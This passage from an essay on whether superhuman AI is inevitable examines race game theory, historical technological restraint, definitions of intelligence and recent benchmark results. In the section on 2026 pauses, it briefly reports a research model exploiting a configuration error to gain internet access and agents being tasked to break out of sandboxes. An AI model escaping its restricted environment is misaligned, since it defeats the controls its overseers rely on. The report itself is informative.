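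Her numbers imply that a side should build regardless of what its rival does if the risk is below 45%, and never build if it is above 90%. Between those figures, it should build only if it expects its rival to. Grace stresses that the payoffs are invented and that extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of the research. If the loss from destruction is set at a thousand units instead of ten, the risk below which a side should start a race falls from 45% to about 0.9%. The risk below which it should join one stays at 90%, because once the rival is building, both sides face the danger even if one holds back.

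Vinge claims that even frightened governments would keep developing superhuman AI. In Grace's game, this is wrong for governments that expect near-certain destruction, because they have nothing to gain. It may be right for governments that see a moderate risk and distrust each other. Decisions in the game depend on the risk that players believe in, so a company that wrongly thinks its machine is safe will race as if it were.

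Grace also tried a model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work benefits the other. In one version, an unsafe machine had a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of causing a lasting but mediocre outcome. Even when the rival put everything into speed, the other side did best by putting everything into safety. Doing so gave up a 50% chance of finishing first but moved the rival, the likely winner, halfway to full safety. The best strategy changes with the model's settings, and Grace concludes only that racing is far from obviously the better choice.

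### Technologies that people held back

Grace's other argument is historical. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or left unused out of concern about safety or ethics. Three of them show how differently restraint can turn out:

- **Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. The Asilomar Conference replaced this moratorium with safety rules in February 1975, about seven months later. The US government issued its own guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years.
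- **Strep A vaccines.** Grace writes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills about 500,000 people a year. That is slightly too strong. A rule of 1979 kept strep A material out of a class of bacterial vaccines until the agency revoked it in 2005, but at least one small trial went ahead before then. No other country licensed a vaccine in those 26 years.
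- **Human cloning and gene editing.** Scottish researchers announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and in almost thirty years nobody has credibly reported cloning a person. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

The moratorium on recombinant DNA worked, but it was a pause to write rules, and the technology then became the basis of an industry. Strep A is a better case against Vinge, because one country's rule did not result in another country getting the vaccine, though the vaccine gives no military advantage and promised modest profits. Cloning is the best of the three examples for Grace's argument. She points out that many countries avoided it without any explicit agreement, though she thinks it would have made them more competitive. But a cloned child takes two decades to grow up,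 while a better AI system can earn money within weeks. He Jiankui's experiment also shows that one small team can break a norm that nearly everyone accepts. The damage from his gene editing was limited to a few children, whereas a single breach of a ban on superhuman AI might defeat the ban's purpose.

Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in the advantage they offer. Borretti notes that Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland once wanted them, and none has them today. But governments limited the spread of a weapon that already existed, whereas a ban on superhuman AI would have to work before anyone built it.

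Grace also thinks that economic forces are weaker than people suppose, even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The eleven-year delay in developing penicillin counts against the idea that valuable inventions arrive as soon as they can, but it fits Bostrom's conjecture, which is about the long run.

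### From decades to forever

All these periods of restraint lasted months or decades. To prevent superhuman AI altogether, a ban would have to last as long as people could build it, and small yearly risks add up. Suppose a worldwide ban has a 2% chance of failing each year. It would have about a 36% chance of surviving for fifty years and less than a 2% chance of surviving for two hundred. If the yearly risk never falls, the ban will almost certainly fail in the end.

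But the yearly risk might fall as people get used to the ban and inspectors get better at their work. If the risk starts at 2% and halves every ten years, the ban has about a 67% chance of never failing. Unlimited time is therefore not enough to make the conjecture true, which also depends on whether restraint gets easier or harder over time.

AI development may become harder to stop over time. Borretti argues that frontier AI is too concentrated to be unstoppable, an argument that is stronger for the next decade than for the next century. By his count, there are in effect two frontier companies, both in the same city, and they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to move the frontier slightly. His count may be too strict, since other observers list four leading laboratories, but governments could certainly find the largest builders today. If the cost of a $500 billion project halved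 every two years, however, it would fall below $500 million after twenty years, and inspectors would have many more places to watch.

### Does technology follow its own path?

Some people who think superhuman AI is inevitable rely on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended this view carefully in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He observed that inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, and that inventions seldom appear far ahead of their time. Both facts suggest that inventions come in a fairly fixed order.

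Historians and sociologists of technology reply that the order looks fixed mainly in hindsight, because paths that nobody took leave few traces. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, which became steadily more accurate for decades. He traced this apparently natural progress to decisions by military services, laboratories and politicians, some of whom wanted missiles that could destroy the enemy's missiles in their silos. Once the similar navigation systems used in airliners were accurate enough for crossing oceans, manufacturers worked on cost and reliability instead.

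MacKenzie's comparison shows that what people pay for determines which qualities improve. Buyers of AI might likewise settle for cheap, reliable systems that are good enough for their work. But his evidence also partly supports Vinge, since accuracy kept rising where two rival powers were competing.

Fisher and Severini find determinism in the work of Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, whose book *The Coming Wave* (2023) presents exponential progress as certain. Sometimes he treats this progress as a property of technology itself, and sometimes he attributes it to demand, falling costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. If incentives drive the progress, however, a government could slow it by changing them.

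Bostrom's conjecture does not require strong determinism. He allowed that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or not at all.

### Belief as a cause of the race

Fisher and Severini also claim that belief in inevitability helps drive the race. A company or government that thinks somebody will certainly build AGI has a strong reason to build it first. Its investment then alarms its rivals, who invest too. They argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be mainly because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

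This argument is about incentives and is not based on measurements of anyone's beliefs or spending. Grace's game shows how it could work. At a 50% risk of destruction, "neither builds" and "both build" are each stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. With her payoffs, a side does better to build if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is more than 20%. Two sides that would both prefer to stop can therefore end up racing because neither is confident enough that the other will stop.

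Borretti describes the same reasoning among AI executives, who conclude that they must build superhuman AI first and build it right, and among national-security officials, who conclude that they must beat China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz applies this reasoning to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic hopes its example will lead competitors to adopt responsible practices, but Mowshowitz replies that by racing to superintelligence, the company leads them to race as well.

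Belief can't be the whole explanation. Companies that had never heard of the singularity would still compete to sell better AI systems, because customers pay for them. Fisher and Severini's account is most convincing for spending that current sales would not justify, but they do not say how much of total spending that is.

### The calls for a slowdown

If expectations matter, public promises to slow down might matter too, and several appeared in 2025 and 2026. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported its development and there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July 2026.

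In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. The US government has refused to slow development.

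Even people who call for a slower pace mostly assume that somebody will build very powerful AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends on the choices of builders and societies, rather than being fixed by chance. But he takes for granted "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", and in such a world he emphasizes how they build it.

### How long did the pauses last?

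OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

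On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay at Anthropic, which would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, he said no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable.

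The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. It still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already told investors in its stock-market prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, so the delay did not interrupt its sales.

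The same post describes a case in which waiting set a company back more. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up much of its several-month lead over competitors. Vinge would have expected roughly this, since one company waited while the others kept going. OpenAI's leaders seem to agree. They said their September pause hurt them competitively, and they asked for common standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days where Anthropic now waits 14.

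These pauses show that a company in a race can stop, at least briefly. They are much weaker evidence about whether anyone will build superhuman AI. Both companies stopped to make further training safer and intended to resume, and a six-week delay barely changes a forecast of 2047.

The short pauses are not good evidence for inevitability either. OpenAI went back to work after 11 days, but no law in its country required it or its rivals to wait, so we can't infer what it would have done under a treaty. We would learn much more if a company held back for years after a rival overtook it, or if several governments agreed on a limit that outsiders could check. Neither has happened. A halt of three or four years could disprove a forecast of superhuman AI by 2030, but it would not disprove Bostrom's conjecture, which has no deadline.

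## Does intelligence have a physical definition, and does the argument need one?

A physical quantity has a unit and a procedure for measuring it. The unit of energy is the joule, and anyone can measure energy by how much it warms a known mass of water. A gram of sugar releases about 16,500 joules when it burns, regardless of the laboratory or the sugar's intended use.

Intelligence tests provide a procedure but no such unit. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter think this is less facetious than it sounds. But an IQ score only gives a person's place among other people. The average is set at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15, so a score of 200 would belong to about one person in 76 billion. That is roughly nine times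 the number of people alive, so the scale stops working at the point where superhuman AI would begin.

The skeptics are right that intelligence has no agreed physical definition. One version of their objection is that "more intelligent than humans" has no meaning. The other is that the comparison makes sense but intelligence cannot have a growth rate, because a rate requires a numerical scale.

The Mohs hardness scale illustrates the difference. It ranks ten minerals by their ability to scratch one another, with corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. Diamond is harder than corundum, but it isn't 11% harder, because the numbers only give the order. If intelligence were like hardness on the Mohs scale, the second version of the objection would succeed and the first would fail.

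### Kelly's many dimensions and Pinker's many goals

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, defended the first version in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each combines different kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. Kelly expects AI systems to be different from humans rather than superior to them.

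He also predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He points out that machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expects the same of minds because engineers cannot optimize every dimension at once, so a general-purpose mind will perform worse than specialized ones.

Kelly's prediction that no machine will do everything better than people undermines his claim about meaning, because to make it he must know what doing everything better would mean. And his rule about trade-offs holds only between designs with similar resources. A modern phone beats a 1975 pocket calculator at everything, including arithmetic, because it has far more computing power. A warehouse full of computers might have a similar advantage over a brain.

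In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), the psychologist Steven Pinker suggested defining intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Under this definition, whether a basketball strategy is intelligent can depend on whether the team wants to win or lose, and on whether it plays by professional or college rules. Pinker concluded that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that AI will bring only "better and better gadgets".

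The prediction about gadgets now looks wrong. Pinker wrote that nobody used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to answer email or write legal briefs except to show how well it could fake them. People now use a single chatbot for both, and for programming. His point about goals is still correct, but a comparison can depend on circumstances without being meaningless. A racing car is useless in a ploughed field, but it is faster than a bicycle on the roads people have in mind when they compare the two.

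### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter started from almost the same idea as Pinker. They wrote that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Where Pinker saw a separate intelligence for every environment, they took a weighted sum over all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
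- **μ** is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. A chess game that pays a reward for winning is one example. The sum (Σ) covers every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate, as long as the total reward cannot exceed 1.
- ***V*(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- ***K*(μ)** is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it.
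- **2^(−*K*(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.

Simple environments therefore count for more. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 is using it, because a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explicitly rejects this justification.

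The formula sensibly gives a low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue would earn a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. According to Legg and Hutter, a very simple program that records which actions have led to rewards, and mostly repeats them, would score higher.

However, the formula fails as a physical definition. Nobody can calculate *K* exactly, so nobody can measure an agent's exact score, although approximations exist. The formula also has no terms for energy, mass or time. The agent and environment take turns, so two agents that make the same choices get the same score, even if one takes a second per choice and the other takes a year.

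The length of the shortest program also depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. They considered this a minor problem because switching machines adds at most the length of a translation program to *K*, and they expected that program to be short for any reasonable machine.

But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a few bits can change the ranking completely. Suppose that every program needs ten extra bits on the new machine. All the old weights shrink by a factor of about a thousand, which leaves 99.9% of the weight for a single rigged environment. In one of the paper's examples, this environment gives the agent either full reward forever or nothing forever, depending on its first action. An agent that happens to pick the right action then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001,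 however well it does in the other environments.

Someone can choose a reference machine that puts almost any agent near the top, including one that does nothing. On another machine, AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, ranks near the bottom. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective", though they admit that such machines are unnatural. Even if we allowed only machines that need a short translation to and from a standard one, somebody would still have to choose the standard.

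### Efficiency, entropy and joules

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different kind of measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than the skills it already has. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes this as capability per unit of input, where the inputs can include training data, built-in knowledge and computing power.

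By Chollet's measure, GPT-3 was not very intelligent. Pinker estimated that its training text was equivalent to 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas a child speaks fairly well after three years. But the measure still depends on which skills count and on how one combines data and computing power. The forecasts are also about performance rather than learning efficiency. A machine that learns thousands of times less efficiently than a child could still outperform the best humans at nearly all tasks, if its builders can afford the data and electricity.

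Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer tried to derive intelligent behaviour from physics in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013). They proposed a force that pushes a system towards the states that leave the greatest variety of futures open:

*F* = *T* × ∇*S*

Here *S* is the entropy, or variety, of the paths the system could follow over a chosen period. The gradient ∇*S* points in the direction in which that variety grows fastest, and *T* sets the strength of the force. In their simulations, the force moved a particle to the middle of a box and kept a pole balanced upright on a moving cart.

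Their proposal uses physical units and does not need an externally specified goal. In *The New Yorker* that year, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that real particles do not drift to the middle of their boxes, and that the simulations covered only toy problems. People also close off options on purpose, for example when they marry. Even if the theory were right, it would explain behaviour but not provide a score for comparing a person with a machine.

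Physical theories of intelligence have multiplied since then. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), which proposes one based on thermodynamics, cites at least six others from 2025 and 2026. Several divide some kind of achievement by the physical resources it requires. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), for example, links intelligence to the energy a computer must use for operations it cannot reverse.

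Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the goal-directed work an agent produces per nat of information that it processes irreversibly. This measure has a physical unit, joules per nat (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But someone still has to specify the goal, and doing a lot of physical work need not take much thought. Because Fagan counts the later effects that a small intervention sets off, a one-bit controller that opens the gates of a dam would seem to score far higher than a mathematician who proves a theorem.

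Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, use two measures, both in bits per joule: how much an agent learns about the structure of its environment, and how much control its actions give it over what it later senses. They warn that the results depend on the chosen benchmark and are not a universal intelligence score. The results also depend on which energy one counts. They prove that if the energy needed to supply blank memory is left out, an agent can store information while giving off arbitrarily little heat, so its score has no upper limit.

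All three measures are measures of efficiency, which is different from ability. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre uses 50 million times as much power, so it could outperform every human at every task and still be less efficient than any human. We therefore could not use even a perfect measure of efficiency to determine whether a machine is superhuman.

### Aaronson's thousandfold Einstein

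If no definition works, supporters of the forecast have to compare machine and human intelligence without one. Aaronson admits he has no principled definition of general intelligence. Instead, he imagines an AI that responds as Albert Einstein would but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. He then adds fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, with thousands of copies working together. He thinks almost anyone would call this superintelligence, so whether people can build it is a question for engineers, not philosophers.

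Pinker replied that Aaronson was putting off defining superintelligence. "In many areas Einstein was no Einstein", he wrote, and gave Einstein's proposal for a world government as an example. He also doubted that speed would help much in science, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra symbol doubles the number of theories, a scientist who searches a thousand times faster can reach theories only about ten symbols longer in the same time.

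Aaronson answered that he had started with a machine as good as Einstein at finding shortcuts through all those theories, and then made it faster. This seems right. Einstein took about ten years to get from special to general relativity, so a copy that thinks a thousand times faster would need less than four days of thinking. Pinker's calculation limits what the fast copy could discover that Einstein could not. Experiments would still take time, as Pinker also pointed out, but that objection concerns the speed of discovery rather than the definition of intelligence.

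The example shows that superhuman performance does not require more intelligence. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the fast Einstein gets the same score as the original. Hutter (2012) also separates speed from intelligence in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, and observes that if a simulated world and everyone in it sped up together, the inhabitants would not notice.

A single fast Einstein would not be superhuman AI as defined here, since he would still lose to a grandmaster at chess. A system that combined fast versions of the best people in every field could qualify, because speed counts as better performance on any task with a deadline.

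### Better at every task

Chalmers also avoids defining intelligence. As Hutter summarizes his argument, there is something like intelligence, many mental abilities correlate with it, and those abilities might explode, so intelligence might explode too. The correlation is the weak step, because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, but machines need not follow the same pattern. A pocket calculator, for example, is far better at arithmetic than any person but cannot read a sentence.

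The comparison is easier if a machine is better at every task. The scores below are invented.

| Task | Best human | Machine X | Machine Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 80 | 60 | 85 |
| Medical diagnosis | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| Chess | 60 | 90 | 90 |

Whether machine X is better than the human depends on how much each task counts. If all three count equally, X averages 75 and the human 70. If translation counts for 80% and the other two for 10% each, the human averages 77 and X 64.5. Machine Y beats the human on any weighting because it scores higher on every task. Changing the scores on any task would not alter this, as long as their order stayed the same.

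Kelly's squirrel is like machine X. It remembers acorns better than people do but is worse at most other things, so whether it counts as more intelligent than a person depends on how much weight each ability gets. Superhuman AI would be much closer to machine Y.

Superhuman AI only has to be better at *nearly* all tasks, so some ways of weighting the tasks will still favour people. Suppose a machine scores ten points more than the best human on 98 tasks out of 100 and ten points less on the other two. The human has the higher overall score only if those two tasks carry more than half of the total weight. Someone could choose such a weighting, but would have to explain why two tasks matter more than the other 98 combined.

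Leike and Hutter also found a limit to this argument. They proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment their theory covers and better in at least one. For any agent, however foolish, one can invent an environment that gives full reward for doing what that agent would do and nothing for doing anything else. No machine can therefore be better than people at every conceivable task.

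But the claim that superhuman AI is possible is about tasks that people recognize as intellectual work, such as proving theorems, diagnosing diseases and writing software, and not about tasks such as imitating a fool. People may disagree about which tasks belong on the list, but a machine that is clearly ahead of humans on nearly all of them will be ahead on any reasonable list. The first version of the objection therefore doesn't refute the claim that superhuman AI is possible, although it does refute the claim that minds have a single ranking for all purposes.

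### Temperature before thermodynamics

The history of temperature supports the same conclusion. People knew that boiling water was hotter than ice long before anyone could explain heat. Daniel Fahrenheit made reliable thermometers in the early eighteenth century, when many scientists believed that heat was a kind of fluid. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer could give the same reading at the freezing and boiling points of water and still differ by several degrees in between. Their users could agree on which of two baths was hotter without agreeing on how much hotter.

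When two objects touch, heat flows from the hotter one to the colder one, whatever they are made of. This gives a single physical test of which is hotter, but no such test exists for which of two minds is more intelligent. Scientists also had to learn that heat and temperature are different. A lake holds far more heat than a cup of hot tea, even though the tea is hotter. "Intelligence" may likewise turn out to cover several quantities, such as skill and Chollet's efficiency of learning.

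Temperature also shows why growth rates are harder to define than rankings. When a room warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the Celsius figure doubles. In Fahrenheit, the same change is from 50 to 68, an increase of 36%. In kelvins, which start at absolute zero, the increase is 3.5%. Physicists regard the last figure as the meaningful one because absolute zero is a real lower limit. Without an agreed zero for intelligence, the claim that it grows by 50% a year has no definite meaning.

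### One record of progress on three scales

The computer scientist Toby Walsh raised the second version of the objection in 2016. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports his argument that the singularity is supposed to involve ever faster growth in intelligence, but it is unclear how to measure intelligence. Ord shows that this problem would remain even if everyone agreed on how to rank systems by intelligence, because one would still have to assign numbers to them.

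Ord's example is chess. Players and programs have Elo ratings, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. He notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, so their odds of winning have grown exponentially. The table, which leaves out draws, shows an imaginary program that gains 400 points every ten years and keeps playing an opponent rated 2,000.

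| Year | Elo rating | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 20 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 30 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games. Progress is steady in Elo points, exponential in odds, and nearly stopped in the share of games won. None of the three is the true scale of chess ability, so we can't say whether progress in chess is really exponential.

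Skeptics can make this mistake too. Kelly writes that there is no evidence that intelligence is increasing exponentially, "no matter how you measure it". Chess ability measured by the odds of winning is a counterexample, at least for one kind of intelligence. His claim that AI systems are not getting twice as smart every three years also assumes the single scale that he says does not exist. When Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence of exponential growth, Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computing, so ability rises linearly as computing grows exponentially.

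### What survives a change of scale?

A forecast that superhuman AI will exist by 2047 needs a list of tasks and a test for each, but it doesn't need a unit of intelligence. Changing the scale doesn't affect rankings or the date on which a machine overtakes people, as long as the scores stay in the same order. For example, if a chess program passes the world champion in a certain year, the year is the same whether we measure skill in Elo points or in odds.

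The shape of a growth curve usually changes with the scale of measurement. Growth that is "exponential", "accelerating" or subject to "diminishing returns" on one scale may not be on another, as in the chess example.

A mathematical singularity is more robust to a change of measure. Ord calls two measures "similar" if one grows without limit whenever the other does. If one reaches infinity on a certain date, the other reaches it on the same date. For example, in the hyperbolic growth described earlier, infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. The logarithm of the quantity counts these doublings. It rises much more slowly than the quantity, but it also passes every finite number before year 20.

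This protection disappears if one of the scales has a maximum. Ord compares two measures of reliability, the average time between a system's mistakes and the percentage of answers it gets right. If the system reaches perfection on a certain date, the first measure becomes infinite and the second reaches 100%. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. They found one at the edge of a black hole in the equations of 1916, and took decades to establish that nothing becomes infinite there.

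The same caution applies to a widely used measure of AI ability, the time horizon. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on tasks like the ones in the test. The system might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

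Hutter shows that changing the scale used to measure intelligence can produce a singularity. Scores in Legg and Hutter's formula never exceed 1. If a chess program's score *I* rises steadily towards 1, the score of perfect play, then 1/(1 − *I*) rises from 10 at *I* = 0.9 to 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, and becomes infinite when *I* reaches 1. Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity that probably involves no real explosion of intelligence. He finds the original scale more natural because a program at 0.999 plays only slightly worse than a perfect one.

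Even with a maximum score, small differences can matter. Hutter adds that a tiny lead might decide who survives or gains power, as a split second can decide a race. We also can't infer from the maximum how far below it humans are. Kelly asks why we could not already be at the top. Hutter doubts that we are, but says he cannot rule it out.

The second version of the objection therefore succeeds against anyone who predicts that intelligence will grow exponentially, or become infinite, without saying how to measure it. It does not refute every forecast of an explosion, because supporters can often forecast a quantity that already has a unit. Some recent models, for example, describe growth in computational efficiency, the useful work that an AI system gets from each unit of computing. Ord observes that this is strictly an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion.

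Good's idea also has consequences that can be measured in time. AI systems might take a year to design their successors, which might take six months to design the next generation, which might take three months to design the one after that. If each generation improved on some fixed set of tests by at least as much as the previous one had, progress would be speeding up in a plain physical sense, and measuring it would not require a unit of intelligence.

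## Have AI systems passed humans by the measures that exist?

Since intelligence has no unit, the evidence has to come from tests that people and machines can both take. AI systems now beat people on some of these tests, but those people may be typical members of the public, professionals or the world's best specialists. Superhuman AI would have to beat the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

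### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract, turn-based computer games that come without instructions. A player has to find out by trial and error what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The ARC-AGI tests are based on Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, so players who need fewer actions score higher.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, also says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't necessarily mean that any one person can solve them all. For the previous version, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that at least two people solved each task, out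 of the two to ten who tried it.

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what information the model keeps between moves. The Standard harness kept only the notes Astra wrote, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. Memory made more difference than reasoning effort, since Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness when its reasoning setting was "none".

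The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with its rivals. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures came from different harnesses and that TNW had also made the mistake of comparing them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the harness mattered for Sol. But 99.9% seems the better figure for comparing Astra with people, since people also remember their recent thoughts.

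With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here. Astra clearly beat the typical person, but we can learn little from a median about how it compares with the best players. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

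### Research mathematics and expert questions

FrontierMath Tier 4, a test from the research organization Epoch AI, consists of research-level mathematics problems with definite answers that a computer can check. The best system solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43. Epoch then declared the test saturated, meaning that its problems had become too easy to show differences between the best systems.

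Nobody has published a human score for Tier 4. In 2025 Epoch gave 23 easier FrontierMath problems to eight teams, made up of about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists. The average team solved 19% in four and a half hours, and the teams together solved 35%. A single mathematician working for an afternoon would almost certainly do far worse than Astra on Tier 4, because nobody specializes in every field it covers. A group of the right specialists might match Astra if they had several months.

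Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from about a thousand specialists, on subjects from ancient inscriptions to hummingbird anatomy. It has no measured human baseline either. Someone who knows the subject should be able to answer each question, but no one could answer more than a small part of the exam. The best models scored below 10% at its launch in January 2025. Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and 44.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, both without search tools. Stronger models have appeared since, so the best score is now at least 44.4%.

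The most striking claim in mathematics comes from Mowshowitz, who reports in *AI #196* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He adds that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A newsletter is weak evidence for so large a claim. If the proof holds, a mathematician and an AI together solved a problem that no person had solved alone.

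### How long a task can an AI system finish?

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon, which uses human working time as its yardstick. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
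2. An AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which shows how the chance of success falls as the human time rises.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI system works on it. When a system succeeds, it is typically several times faster than the person.

METR's older set of tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

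Horizons are much shorter at higher reliability. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on LessWrong, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80%. If the same curve held up to 99%, its horizon would be about half a minute, though this is a rough extrapolation. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

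Giving an AI system more attempts at a task does not always help. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

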